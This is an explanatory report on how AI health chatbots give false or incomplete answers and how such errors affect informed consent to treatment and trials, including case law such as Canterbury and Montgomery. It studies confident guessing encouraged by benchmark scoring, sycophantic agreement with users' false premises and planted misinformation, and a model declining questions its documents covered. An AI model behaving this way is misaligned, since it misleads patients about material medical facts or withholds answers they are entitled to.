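# False and inaccurate answers from AI health-information tools, and human review as a safeguard for consent

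## What are these tools, and what does valid consent require?

AI health-information tools are programs that answer questions about illness, treatment and medical research in ordinary language. Most of the newer ones run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. People use them to look up symptoms and to understand forms that a hospital or research team has asked them to sign. The answers are usually fluent but sometimes wrong. Consent is valid only when a capable person is adequately informed and chooses freely, so a wrong answer shortly before someone agrees to an operation or a study can undermine their consent.

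Suppose a man with rheumatoid arthritis is invited by his hospital to join a trial of a new drug. He reads the information sheet, then asks a chatbot whether dropping out would affect his ordinary care. The chatbot replies that patients who withdraw early usually have to move to another clinic, because the company running the trial has been paying for their appointments. This is false. Research rules in the United States and most other countries let participants leave a study at any time without losing the ordinary care they are entitled to. The man might turn down a trial he would have liked to join, or he might join, regret it, and stay because he thinks he would lose his rheumatologist if he left.

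The claim about changing clinics is a *hallucination*, a fluent statement that is false or not supported by the source it should rest on. A reply could also mislead him without saying anything false. If it read only "your ordinary care will continue", he would not learn that his supply of the trial drug would stop when he left. Leaving out something the person needed to know is an *omission*. Omissions are harder to spot because there is nothing on the screen to check. In *Augmenting research consent*, an ethical analysis of LLMs in research enrolment, Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) point out that a chatbot may never mention a key fact about a study if the participant's questions do not lead there.

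### Language models and scripted chatbots

An LLM is a system trained to predict text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing until it is good at predicting how a passage continues, then train it further to answer questions helpfully. When someone types a question, the model calculates which words or fragments of words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete. The model therefore generated the sentence about changing clinics on the spot, and no person had written or read it before the man saw it. If he asked again, he might get different wording or a different answer.

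The developers of a rule-based chatbot, by contrast, write every reply in advance, and the program matches the user's question, or the button the user clicks, to one of them. If the developers didn't anticipate a question, the program gives a stock apology or the closest reply it has. A fixed script is useful in research because an ethics committee, the body that approves research on people (in the United States, an institutional review board or IRB), can read every reply before any participant sees it.

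The literature has sometimes confused scripted tools with LLMs. Allen and colleagues found one earlier study that claimed to use an LLM to obtain consent for genomic research, but they noted that its tool ran on fixed responses. As of December 2024, they knew of no one who had built and tested an LLM for research consent. They also concede that researchers who must keep to committee-approved wording may find a scripted tool easier to use. Unlike a script, an LLM can respond to a person's worry in their own terms. It can also translate, simplify, or ask the person to explain the study back to check that they understand it.

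Digital tools for consent to treatment have a longer record, though most are not chatbots. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* (Goldschmitt, Gleim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies published between January 2012 and June 2024. Eight studied AI that answered patients' questions or generated documents. Six studied videos, and the rest ranged from websites and interactive applications to telemedicine in general.

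### Four ways patients meet a language model

The man in the example used a general chatbot, which is open to anyone and built for all purposes. It does not have the trial's documents unless he pastes them in, and nobody at his hospital sees the conversation. It may, however, have a good deal of his health information. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that US users could connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT, so that it could, for example, compare a new lab result with earlier ones. The announcement also warns that ChatGPT can still make mistakes and encourages people to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider.

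Some hospitals now run their own chatbots. Newsweek's *Hospitals Are Deploying AI Chatbots. Doctors Are Divided*, from April 2026, describes tools that draw on the patient's record and can steer the patient towards an appointment. One of them is inside the portal where patients read their test results. US health-privacy law covers what patients type into that portal, but generally not what they type into consumer chatbots. Patients use the portal chatbot mostly for lab results, questions left over from a consultation and general health questions. The head of research at the company that makes it told Newsweek that people should not base treatment decisions solely on its output.

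An assistant tied to one consent document has the much narrower job of answering questions about a particular study or procedure. *RESPECT* presents such a tool for research participants. The tool uses *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which the model answers from passages fetched from chosen documents. If a participant asked about dropping out, a RAG assistant would find the paragraph on withdrawal in the trial's information sheet and base its reply on it. The published version of *RESPECT*, from 2026, describes the tool as the first RAG-based LLM tool for research consent, so the category is young. For treatment consent, Donner et al. (2025) tested a customised chatbot for patients facing a hip replacement. The patients still strongly preferred a physician to lead the consent discussion, and Donner et al. recommend the chatbot as an addition to that discussion.

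The fourth kind of tool is an LLM that drafts replies to messages patients send through their clinic's messaging system. A nurse or doctor edits the draft and sends it, so a patient may read a model's words without ever opening a chatbot. This is the clearest example of a *human in the loop*, meaning a person who checks, corrects or can stop the system's output. Here, the nurse reads the draft, sees the sentence about changing clinics and deletes it. The other three kinds of tool normally send their answers straight to the patient, and any human check comes later or not at all.

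### How many people ask

In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, 34% said they ever use chatbots for health. Some of their reasons are closely related to consent: 22% of all adults use chatbots for information about treatments, 22% to learn more about a diagnosis from a doctor, and 20% to help understand lab results. Deciding whether to join a study was not among the eight reasons Pew offered, so the survey has no figure for people in the arthritis patient's position.

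Polls that ask about a fixed period give slightly lower numbers. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a March poll by the US health-policy research organisation, found that 32% of adults had used chatbots for this purpose in the past year. KFF's May poll (2026) found that 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Pew Research Center found that use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over, although older people generally have more medical decisions to make.

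Most people who use chatbots for health information use them in addition to a doctor. AP's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) cites a poll in which about eight in ten adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, against about three in ten from AI. In another poll it cites, majorities of recent AI users had turned to it for research before seeing a doctor or after an appointment, when people think over what a doctor has proposed. KFF found that 69% of those who use AI for health at least monthly felt confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot. The man in the example might well have said the same, and nothing in the reply would have made him suspicious.

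Worldwide numbers come mainly from the companies. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that more than 300 million people a week brought health-related questions to ChatGPT, up from the 230 million in its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* that January. The category is broad and includes exercise routines as well as lab results. In the United States, Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* independently analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations shared by an opt-in panel. Health was the largest of 28 subjects and the main topic of 10.2% of conversations, and 49% of the panel had at least one conversation that touched on it. Users asked a question in four in five health conversations, and in few did they ask ChatGPT to write or produce something.

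### The parts of valid consent

Bioethicists usually divide valid consent into capacity, disclosure, understanding and voluntariness. A chatbot's answer can bear on each of them, though not equally.

Capacity is the ability to take in the relevant information, weigh it and reach a decision. A wrong answer from an AI tool does not remove a patient's capacity. When a patient lacks capacity, as a young child does, someone else has to decide, and relatives consult chatbots too. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* reports an OpenAI estimate that in October 2026 Americans sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week about someone else's healthcare.

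The doctor or researcher must tell the person what will happen, what the risks and likely benefits are, and what the alternatives are, including doing nothing. This duty of disclosure centres on material information, which is anything that a reasonable person, or this particular person, would probably give weight to in deciding. A false statement or omission about such information is a material error. For example, whether a patient would lose access to his regular clinic if he left a trial is plainly material, while the colour of the tablets almost never is.

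Understanding is separate from disclosure, because people can receive every fact and grasp few of them. MRCT Center (2026), a group that works on clinical trials, describes consent forms as lengthy and written above most participants' reading level. Treatment forms have similar faults. Goldschmitt and colleagues cite research in which patients did not read the forms thoroughly, preferred to hear the information from a person, and understood it better that way. The best argument for using chatbots in consent is that a patient who could not follow the form may finally understand the procedure after ten minutes of questions. The main danger is that a false answer can replace a correct disclosure with a mistaken belief, and the signed form will not show that this happened.

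Voluntariness means choosing without coercion, manipulation or undue pressure. The arthritis patient stays in the trial because a false answer made him afraid of losing his clinic. Accurate answers can also put pressure on people through their tone and framing. SciBiome's *Can AI keep informed consent neutral?*, a research group's account of its case study on a cancer-drug trial, warns that these are hard to predict and control in an LLM's replies. Allen and colleagues report that some critics want an immediate ban on LLMs in research consent for this reason. They propose a milder rule of thumb, that the chatbot should be no more and no less persuasive than a human researcher, who may also use vivid language. They admit that persuasion and coercion are hard to distinguish in practice.

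### Treatment and research

These parts apply whether a person is agreeing to treatment or to research. A doctor proposes an operation because it should help the patient, but a trial is meant to produce knowledge, mostly to benefit future patients, and chance may decide whether a participant gets the new drug, the standard one or a placebo. Participants therefore have questions that ordinary patients rarely need to ask. According to a column in the trade publication Clinical Leader (2026), chatbots will bring up practical ones, such as how many visits there are, how often staff draw blood and whether the participant must stop a current treatment.

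Goldschmitt and colleagues left trial consent out of their review because, they argue, its emotional and administrative setting is different. Patients facing a procedure often have immediate risks and little time, whereas the personal risk in research is typically minimal. That is true of a questionnaire or a blood sample but not of the first use of a cancer drug in humans, so a tool that is safe enough for explaining a survey may not be safe enough for explaining such a trial. Their administrative point is stronger, because treatment consent has to fit into a working day on the ward, while a study may have staff and money set aside for it.

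### The form and the conversation

Consent to research typically has two components, a written information sheet and a conversation with a researcher, who also witnesses the signature. Ethics committees focus on the documents, approving the sheet and the consent form in advance, often down to the exact wording. Allen and colleagues describe the conversation as largely up to the individual researcher. No committee reviews it, and there is seldom a record of it. Similarly, in treatment, a hospital can set the wording of a consent form in advance, but not what a surgeon will say when a patient asks what "rare" means.

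Clarifications are part of this unscripted half. A clarification answers a question that a patient or participant asks about information already given. The arthritis patient was asking for one, because he had the sheet and wanted to know what a line in it meant for him.

A chatbot doesn't fit neatly into this division, because its answers are written, like the form, but produced one at a time, like remarks in a conversation. Allen and colleagues observe that most jurisdictions require a committee to approve all research consent materials in advance, which is impossible for replies that do not exist until someone asks. They think committees may be more lenient where an LLM supports or replaces the conversation than where it replaces the sheet, since nobody standardises the conversation now. They add that human consent-taking is itself prone to error and bias, so a chatbot need only be as good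 as the human process. It could be better in one respect, because it leaves a transcript that researchers can audit.

That benefit depends on who runs the tool. A research team can read the transcripts of its own assistant and build in *escalation*, which means passing a question or suspected error to a person with the knowledge and authority to deal with it. The question about ordinary care would then go to the trial nurse, who would ring the man the next morning. Allen and colleagues consider such referral essential even where the chatbot only supplements the usual sheet and conversation. The general chatbot on the man's own phone can't pass his question to the trial nurse. It can suggest that he ask the nurse, but unless he does, the research team will never learn what he read.

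## Why do language models give false answers to health questions?

The reply about changing clinics could have several causes. The model may not have had the fact and may have made up something that sounds typical of trials. Its developers may have trained it in a way that rewards answering over admitting it doesn't know. The wording of the man's question, "Will I need a new clinic if I drop out?", may have suggested the answer. Or the program may have had the right document but used the wrong paragraph. Newer models have improved much more on some of these causes than on others.

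### Facts that training cannot supply

An LLM learns which text is likely. This makes it fairly reliable on basic medical facts, because so many pages repeat them. Thousands of pages warn that methotrexate, a standard arthritis drug, can harm a developing baby, so a model trained on them will rarely get this wrong. But the visit schedule of a particular trial may appear only in a protocol and an information sheet that the company never put online, and the model can't learn it from text about other trials. It can still produce a plausible schedule, with a visit every four weeks and blood tests at each, because it has learned what trial schedules usually look like. The same problem arises with a hospital's own rules, such as whether it refunds trial participants' parking.

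Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put this intuition into mathematical form. In their opening example, they asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. A person's birthday can't be worked out from their name, so a model that has not seen the date can only produce one that looks right.

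The proof compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. The model acts as the judge, and passes any statement to which it assigns a probability above 1/N, where N is the number of plausible false statements. Each false statement makes up 1/(2N) of the test. If it passes, the model will also write that statement with a probability above 1/N, which is at least twice its share of the test. Roughly, then:

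error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging

The full version also covers true statements that the judge rejects. It subtracts two corrections, which are the ratio of valid to false statements and the gap between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies in the text. The ratio is small for a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The gap is small for a model that has just finished learning from text. So where a model cannot tell true statements from false ones, it will write false ones, even if every sentence in its training text was true.

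To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues borrow a method of Alan Turing's that uses the number of facts appearing once in a sample to gauge how many are missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, then about a fifth of the birthdays that come up next will be new to the model, and it should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear in the text many times, and models seldom get them wrong. Much of what a trial participant wants to know appears rarely, as most birthdays do.

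The bound applies to a model that has only learned from text, before developers train it further to be helpful and truthful. Even at that stage, it doesn't explain every error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the Nature version of the paper, concede that the bound doesn't easily explain invented references. Models have often made references up, even though authors publicise their work and the same title appears in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

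Training text also contains errors. In *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) asked GPT-4 which mushroom is most effective against cancer. It named turkey tail, a claim they classed as lacking evidence. Other text was once accurate but no longer is. Training stops at a fixed date, so a model without access to newer sources has no information about a trial that opened last month or a side effect that researchers reported after training ended.

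### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

After this first stage, developers train the model further, and test scores strongly influence which version they release. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right about the number of visits in a trial, guessing earns it 0.1 points on average. Even a 1% chance of being right makes the expected score higher for guessing than for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but it could still score a fair answer containing hallucinations above "I don't know".

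The sums change once a wrong answer costs something. Take a rule of one point for a right answer, none for declining and minus three for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, then answering earns, on average,

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

and this is above zero only if p is more than 0.75. At 60% confidence, an answer loses 0.6 points on average. At 90% it gains 0.6. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above confidence t, so a penalty of nine sets the bar at 90%. (The 2025 version of the paper prints the penalty for 75% as two, but its own formula gives three, as the Nature version has it.)

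If the arthritis patient had been told "I don't know, ask the trial nurse," he would only have had to make a phone call, whereas the false reply could keep him in a study he wants to leave. A sensible scoring rule for consent questions would therefore penalize errors heavily, though Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the right size of the penalty depends on the situation and is partly subjective.

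Two OpenAI models were also compared on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined very few. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2%, so it got fewer right (16.0%) but also far fewer wrong (20.8%). If only accuracy counts, o4-mini scores higher. If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses three and declining earns none, o4-mini would average about −2.1 points a question and GPT-5-mini about −0.5, both below the zero scored by a program that always replied "I don't know".

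Scoring models only on right answers also discourages a simple way to reduce errors. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and kept the answer only if the model judged the two replies consistent. Their scores imply that GPT-5's errors fell from about 44% to 14%. Its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so the safer system would rank lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

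This is good evidence that tests reward guessing, but weaker evidence that they cause models to guess, because Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results. SimpleQA also consists of obscure trivia, so its error rates shouldn't be applied to health questions.

### Questions that contain a mistake

Patients often ask questions based on false assumptions. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person with muscle-invasive bladder cancer who has heard that they need immediate surgery and asks how to speed up the recovery. Some effective treatments for this cancer do not involve surgery. A reply that gave only accurate advice on recovery would leave the person thinking that surgery was their only option.

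Language models probably give false answers partly because they learn from text in which replies mostly accept the question's premises. Later training adds to the problem. Developers typically have people rate the model's replies, then adjust the model to earn better ratings. According to *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a 2026 guide for life scientists, this makes models helpful and good at following instructions but also produces *sycophancy*, a systematic tendency to agree with users and avoid contradicting them.

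In a study published in Communications Medicine in August 2025, Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested how readily language models treat invented medical terms as real. They had six models interpret 300 short cases written by doctors, each with one made-up disease, sign or test. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), a reply counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as real. It passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail as possibly wrong or left it out.

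With default settings, the models hallucinated in 50% to 82.7% of cases, averaging 66%. When the researchers added a line to the prompt cautioning that the information might be inaccurate, the average fell to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six models, fell from 53% to 23%. The average reduction was a third, although one of the senior authors says in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* that errors were cut "nearly in half".

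Omar and colleagues also lowered the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, but this made no real difference. The result suggests that an explanation of the fictional test was often the most likely response, and that chance was not the main problem.

No patient will ask about serum neurostatin, the invented test, but patients may well misspell a drug or mishear the name of a scan, which also gives the model a term that matches nothing real. The scoring was also lenient for judging the effect on patients, because a reply passed if it ignored the invented test without saying so, and a patient who read that reply would still believe the test was real.

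*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,103 real questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer the public. In each case, the clinician had corrected a false assumption and steered the person towards a better question. In one post, altered for privacy, a 67-year-old woman on insulin with a red toe asks how best to take out a splinter. She needs someone to examine the foot urgently, because infections in diabetic feet can spread fast. One model's answer advised her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, but then gave her steps for approaching it safely.

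Sambara and colleagues scored separately whether a reply corrected the false assumption and whether it still answered the original question. They found that models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, often did both. Noticing the mistake isn't enough, because a person in a hurry may well read the numbered steps and skip the warning. GPT-5 did the scoring, but two doctors checked a sample and agreed with it 93% of the time.

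The figures in *Cancer-Myth* look worse. On its 585 questions, no model fully corrected the false assumption more than 30% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 27.2% of the time and GPT-4o 5.8%. However, these are old models, and Zhu and colleagues built the set by keeping questions that a model had already failed. About half of the candidate questions were ones that GPT-4o had failed, which helps to explain its very low score. Their earlier trial, with 25 real questions from a cancer charity's website, is more telling. Cancer doctors rated GPT-4-Turbo's replies at 4.13 out of 5, against 3.20 for those of licensed social workers. The doctors still noticed that models left patients' misconceptions uncorrected, which suggests that a model can have excellent medical knowledge and not use it to correct a patient.

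### When the tool has documents to work from

Tools that use RAG give the model documents to supply facts it lacks, which helps a great deal. Nishisako and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 62 questions about cancer. Without documents, both models hallucinated in about 40% of their replies. When they worked from the public website of Japan's National Cancer Center, GPT-4 hallucinated in none of its replies on topics the site covered, and GPT-3.5 did so in 6%.

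Which documents a model works from matters almost as much as whether it has any. When the same models used Google's top results, GPT-4 hallucinated on 6% of the topics that the cancer site covered and GPT-3.5 on 10%. On topics that the site didn't cover, the rates rose to 19% and 35%. Both models recommended the turkey tail mushroom when they worked from Google's results.

Even with good documents, the program can fetch the wrong passage. It usually converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The arthritis patient's question about dropping out might bring up a paragraph on when the company can remove someone from the trial, which uses much the same vocabulary but describes different consequences. An answer that accurately reflects that paragraph will still mislead him.

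A model sometimes declines to answer even when it has the right passage. GPT-4 did not answer 9 of the 31 questions that the cancer site covered. GPT-3.5 answered 30 of the same 31 from the same site, so the system had probably retrieved the right passage in most of those cases and GPT-4 was more cautious. Such a refusal gives the patient no false information, but it leaves out a fact that the document contains.

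In other cases, the documents do not cover the question. An information sheet may not mention whether a participant can have a flu jab halfway through the trial, and a model may then answer based on what trials usually allow. Nishisako and colleagues prompted the models to say so when they did not know the answer. The versions that drew on the cancer site correctly declined all 31 questions that it did not cover, while the versions without documents answered every one. When asked about hospitals for bile duct cancer in one district of Sapporo, the versions without documents listed a hospital that does not exist.

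Documents also go out of date and disagree with one another. Research teams amend information sheets during a trial, for instance when a new side effect emerges. If the old sheet stays in the collection, the model may quote it word for word and still be wrong. The sheet may also list twelve visits while the recruitment leaflet lists ten. Unless somebody has labelled the documents with dates and versions, the model has no good way to tell which one the ethics committee approved last.

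Many answers depend on the patient. Whether the man can keep taking his blood thinner during the trial depends on which drug it is, the dose and how well his kidneys work, and no information sheet contains those details. Sambara and colleagues found that clinicians on the forum often could not answer a question from what the person had written. They asked for more details, or explained that figures for a whole population do not predict what will happen to one person.

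Access to the medical record would fill some of these gaps, but records contain mistakes too. In a second Mount Sinai study, published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026, Omar and colleagues inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries. One example, given in HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to "drink cold milk". Models frequently repeated such advice when it appeared in professional-sounding notes. Appeals to authority made them more likely to accept a false claim, according to *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*. This is a concern for consent because a patient may naturally begin a question with "my consultant told me that".

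Errors can also occur before the question reaches the model. Speech recognition may turn fifteen milligrams into fifty, or a translation may lose the "not" in "they told me not to stop my tablets". The model then answers the altered question, perhaps correctly. The invented-term experiment is the nearest evidence on how models handle a garbled name, and it suggests that they would often explain the garbled version. Medical Economics mentions typing errors and misheard symptoms as everyday causes of such errors.

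### What newer models have changed

Newer models have improved most on errors caused by the model's own weaknesses. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, reliably gets the right number, one. Working in steps should also help when a patient asks how many hospital visits fall before Christmas, if the model has the schedule.

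Guessing has decreased as well. GPT-5-mini declined most of the SimpleQA questions that o4-mini had got wrong or guessed at, and Kalai and colleagues say models hallucinate substantially less than early ones did. But models were still overconfident in their February 2026 experiment, which told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how the scoring favoured declining over a risky guess. Under the rule equivalent to deducting three points for each error, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

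Progress on false premises is harder to judge. In the Lancet study, larger models tended to be less susceptible to planted falsehoods, with exceptions. The University of Nebraska Medical Center, summarising results from 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, reports that the medically tuned models did consistently worse than the general ones.

*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) tested five models in May and June 2026 on 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist, such as a fictitious brace or treatment protocol. Of the 500 replies, 13% contained an error that could change a treatment decision, typically a confident description of the fictitious protocol. The rate ranged only from 10% for the best model to 16% for the worst. The models had no search tool or documents, and Allaf and Ozcan call the exercise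 a stress test, so the 13% does not estimate the error rate in everyday use. The results do show that Claude Opus 4.5, the most recent of the five, still had this weakness. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

A better model helps little if it has no access to the fact. Search can find a visit schedule that the company has published, but not one that exists only in the hospital's files. A RAG tool can answer from those files if someone has loaded them and keeps them current. For some questions, no source exists. In a double-blind trial, for example, neither the patient nor his doctor knows, by design, whether he is getting the drug or a placebo. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the Kalai paper, says that some questions are unanswerable whatever a model's size or search ability, but that a model can still avoid giving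 false answers to them by declining to answer.

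## Which errors can make consent invalid?

Allen and colleagues warn that an LLM may give false answers when "clarifying" information, and that this can make a participant's consent less valid. Often it won't, as when a chatbot gives the wrong opening date for a trial. But a participant may sign without knowing what he has agreed to if the chatbot denies that a doctor will take tissue from his knee. Most errors fall somewhere in between. Whether they matter depends on how important the fact was to the decision, and on whether the person still believed the answer when signing. Philosophers disagree about whether it also depends on what the research team knew.

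The direction of an error also matters, because the main threat to valid consent comes from errors that make a trial or an operation look better than it is. The false answer about changing clinics made the trial look worse to the arthritis patient, so if he signed anyway, the error was not why he agreed. If he refused because of it, he would miss a trial he might have wanted, but nobody would do anything to his body without his permission.

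### What courts count as material

The classic American statement of the law is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a 1959 operation. Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI clerk, had severe back pain, and the surgeon William Spence advised a spinal operation. When Canterbury's mother asked by telephone whether it was serious, Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation". The day after the surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. Spence later put the risk of paralysis from such an operation at about 1%, and said telling patients about it might deter them from surgery they needed.

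The D.C. Circuit based the duty to disclose a risk on what the patient needed to know, while most American courts at the time based it on whether other doctors would have mentioned the risk. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's situation, as the doctor knows or should know it, would probably give the risk weight when deciding about the treatment. Even a very small chance of death or serious disability may be material. Doctors must also explain the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment, but they need not mention dangers that most people already know about, such as infection after surgery.

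The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and there was a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician kept this from her, believing that most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby suffered severe injuries.

Under the *Montgomery* test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second half comes from an Australian case about a woman who was already blind in one eye, so a risk of blindness in the other meant far more to her than it would to most people. The UK judges refused to set a percentage above which a risk becomes material, because a risk's importance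 also depends on how it would affect the patient's life, how much the patient wants the treatment's benefit and what alternatives are available.

The judges objected to an older approach that made the doctor's duty depend partly on whether the patient asked about risks. They argued that the patients who know least need the information most but are the least able to ask for it. A chatbot that only answers questions has the same weakness, even if its answers are accurate. The judges added that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by bombarding a patient with technical details or by routinely collecting a signature.

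For research, the United States has a written list. Under section 46.116 of the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with people, published on the government's eCFR site, researchers must provide what a reasonable person would want to know in order to decide. Rebecca Dresser, a law professor quoted in *Meaningful Informed Consent Tells People What They Want to Know* (2018), traces this standard to the law of negligence and criminal law. The required items include:

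- the purpose of the research, how long participation lasts, and which procedures are experimental
- foreseeable risks, and reasonably expected benefits to the participant or to others
- alternative treatments that might be better for the participant
- how far the records will stay confidential
- whether treatment or compensation is available for injuries, if the research carries more than minimal risk
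- the right to refuse or leave without penalty or loss of benefits

Where appropriate, researchers must also explain extra costs, the consequences of leaving early and roughly how many people will take part. Payment for taking part is not on the list, although most people would want to know about it. An ethics committee may let researchers omit listed items in some minimal-risk studies that would otherwise be impracticable. The list is therefore a good guide to what is usually material, but an error about a listed item does not automatically invalidate consent.

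### Negligence or no consent at all

A patient who was not properly informed may have two legal claims: battery, which means touching someone without valid permission, and negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The D.C. Circuit accepted that uninformed consent does not authorise an operation, so Canterbury might in principle have sued for battery, but he had missed the one-year deadline. His negligence claim survived because the limit for it was three years.

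Negligence is harder to prove in one way, because the undisclosed risk has to happen and the patient has to show that the missing information would have changed the decision. The D.C. Circuit asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, because it did not trust a patient's answer given after the injury. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the judges asked what Montgomery herself would probably have done. They relied heavily on her own obstetrician's evidence in concluding that she would have chosen a caesarean.

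*Montgomery* was a negligence case throughout. Lady Hale, one of the judges, quoted a textbook by Jonathan Herring for the view that the question was whether the doctor had been negligent and whether the doctor had protected the patient's autonomy, not whether the patient had enough information to consent. English courts generally reserve battery for cases where the patient did not understand even in broad terms what the doctor was going to do, or where the doctor deceived the patient about it.

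So if a chatbot understated the risk of infection in the arthritis trial, the man could usually sue only for negligence, and only if he caught an infection. If it left out the fact that a doctor would take tissue from his knee, the procedure could be unlawful. Under the Common Rule, a government department can suspend funding when an institution seriously breaks the rules, whether or not anyone was hurt. A participant who signs because of a false answer and stays well has no injury to sue over, but he may still have an ethical complaint.

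### Honest mistakes

According to *From the Director*, a column by the head of the US research-ethics association PRIM&R, the traditional model of informed consent requires substantial comprehension. The fullest account of this model is a 1986 book by Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp. They hold that a person who consents authorises an act autonomously, and so must understand the facts that bear on the decision. This understanding need not be perfect, but consent fails if the person is badly wrong about something central to the choice, even if everyone who informed them acted in good faith.

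This view is attractive because a mistaken belief does the same damage to the decision wherever it came from, but many research participants misunderstand a great deal. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, cite a survey of American patients in cancer trials in which 29% believed the treatment under study had already been proven the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. If valid consent required those patients to understand this point, much cancer research has gone ahead without it. The philosopher Tom Dougherty describes the dilemma in a 2020 article quoted on a University at Buffalo page. If patients must understand what they hear, malpractice is widespread, but insisting on understanding could end valuable treatment and research.

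Millum and Bromwich avoid the dilemma by separating what researchers must disclose from what participants must understand. They argue from two cases. In the first, a researcher knows that a drug has risks A and B, and nobody yet knows about risk C. She explains A and B, adds that there may be unknown risks, and the participant agrees. This looks like valid consent. In the second, she knows about C but does not disclose it. Everything else is the same, but the consent now looks invalid. The participant understands the same facts in both cases, so his understanding cannot explain the difference.

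They conclude that the purpose of disclosure is to stop researchers from controlling people's decisions by controlling which facts they hear. A researcher must therefore disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the participant would reasonably expect to hear it. If she hides a risk that would have led him to refuse, his consent is invalid, even if she only meant to spare him worry.

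The participant himself needs to understand much less. He must know that someone is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is agreeing to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry describes people as consenting to an act under a certain description. If a doctor asks to take blood and the patient says yes, thinking the question was about traffic, he has not consented to the blood draw. A patient who understands the request can validly consent without knowing all the risks.

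Millum and Bromwich think the consent is still valid even if the researcher is ignorant of risk C only because she has not read the journals that reported it. In their view, she has failed in a separate professional duty to keep up with her field. They also recognise a duty to help people decide well, which becomes stronger as the stakes rise. A researcher might therefore be wrong to enrol a confused person in a trial of brain surgery even if his consent is valid.

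By contrast, Dougherty's earlier *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013) argued that deceiving someone about a "deal breaker" invalidates their consent to sex. A deal breaker is any feature that would have made the person say no, even one that other people would find trivial, such as the deceiver's profession. *Not What I Agreed To*, a later article on the same problem, describes the more common intuition that a lie about condom use is far more serious than a lie about one's interests or tastes. Many people would say that there was still consent after the lesser lie.

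Dougherty's argument is about deliberate deception, so applying it to an honest mistake requires a further step. If what matters is that the consenting person's will was opposed to what actually happened, an innocent error seems to invalidate consent as surely as a lie does, though whoever made the error would be less to blame.

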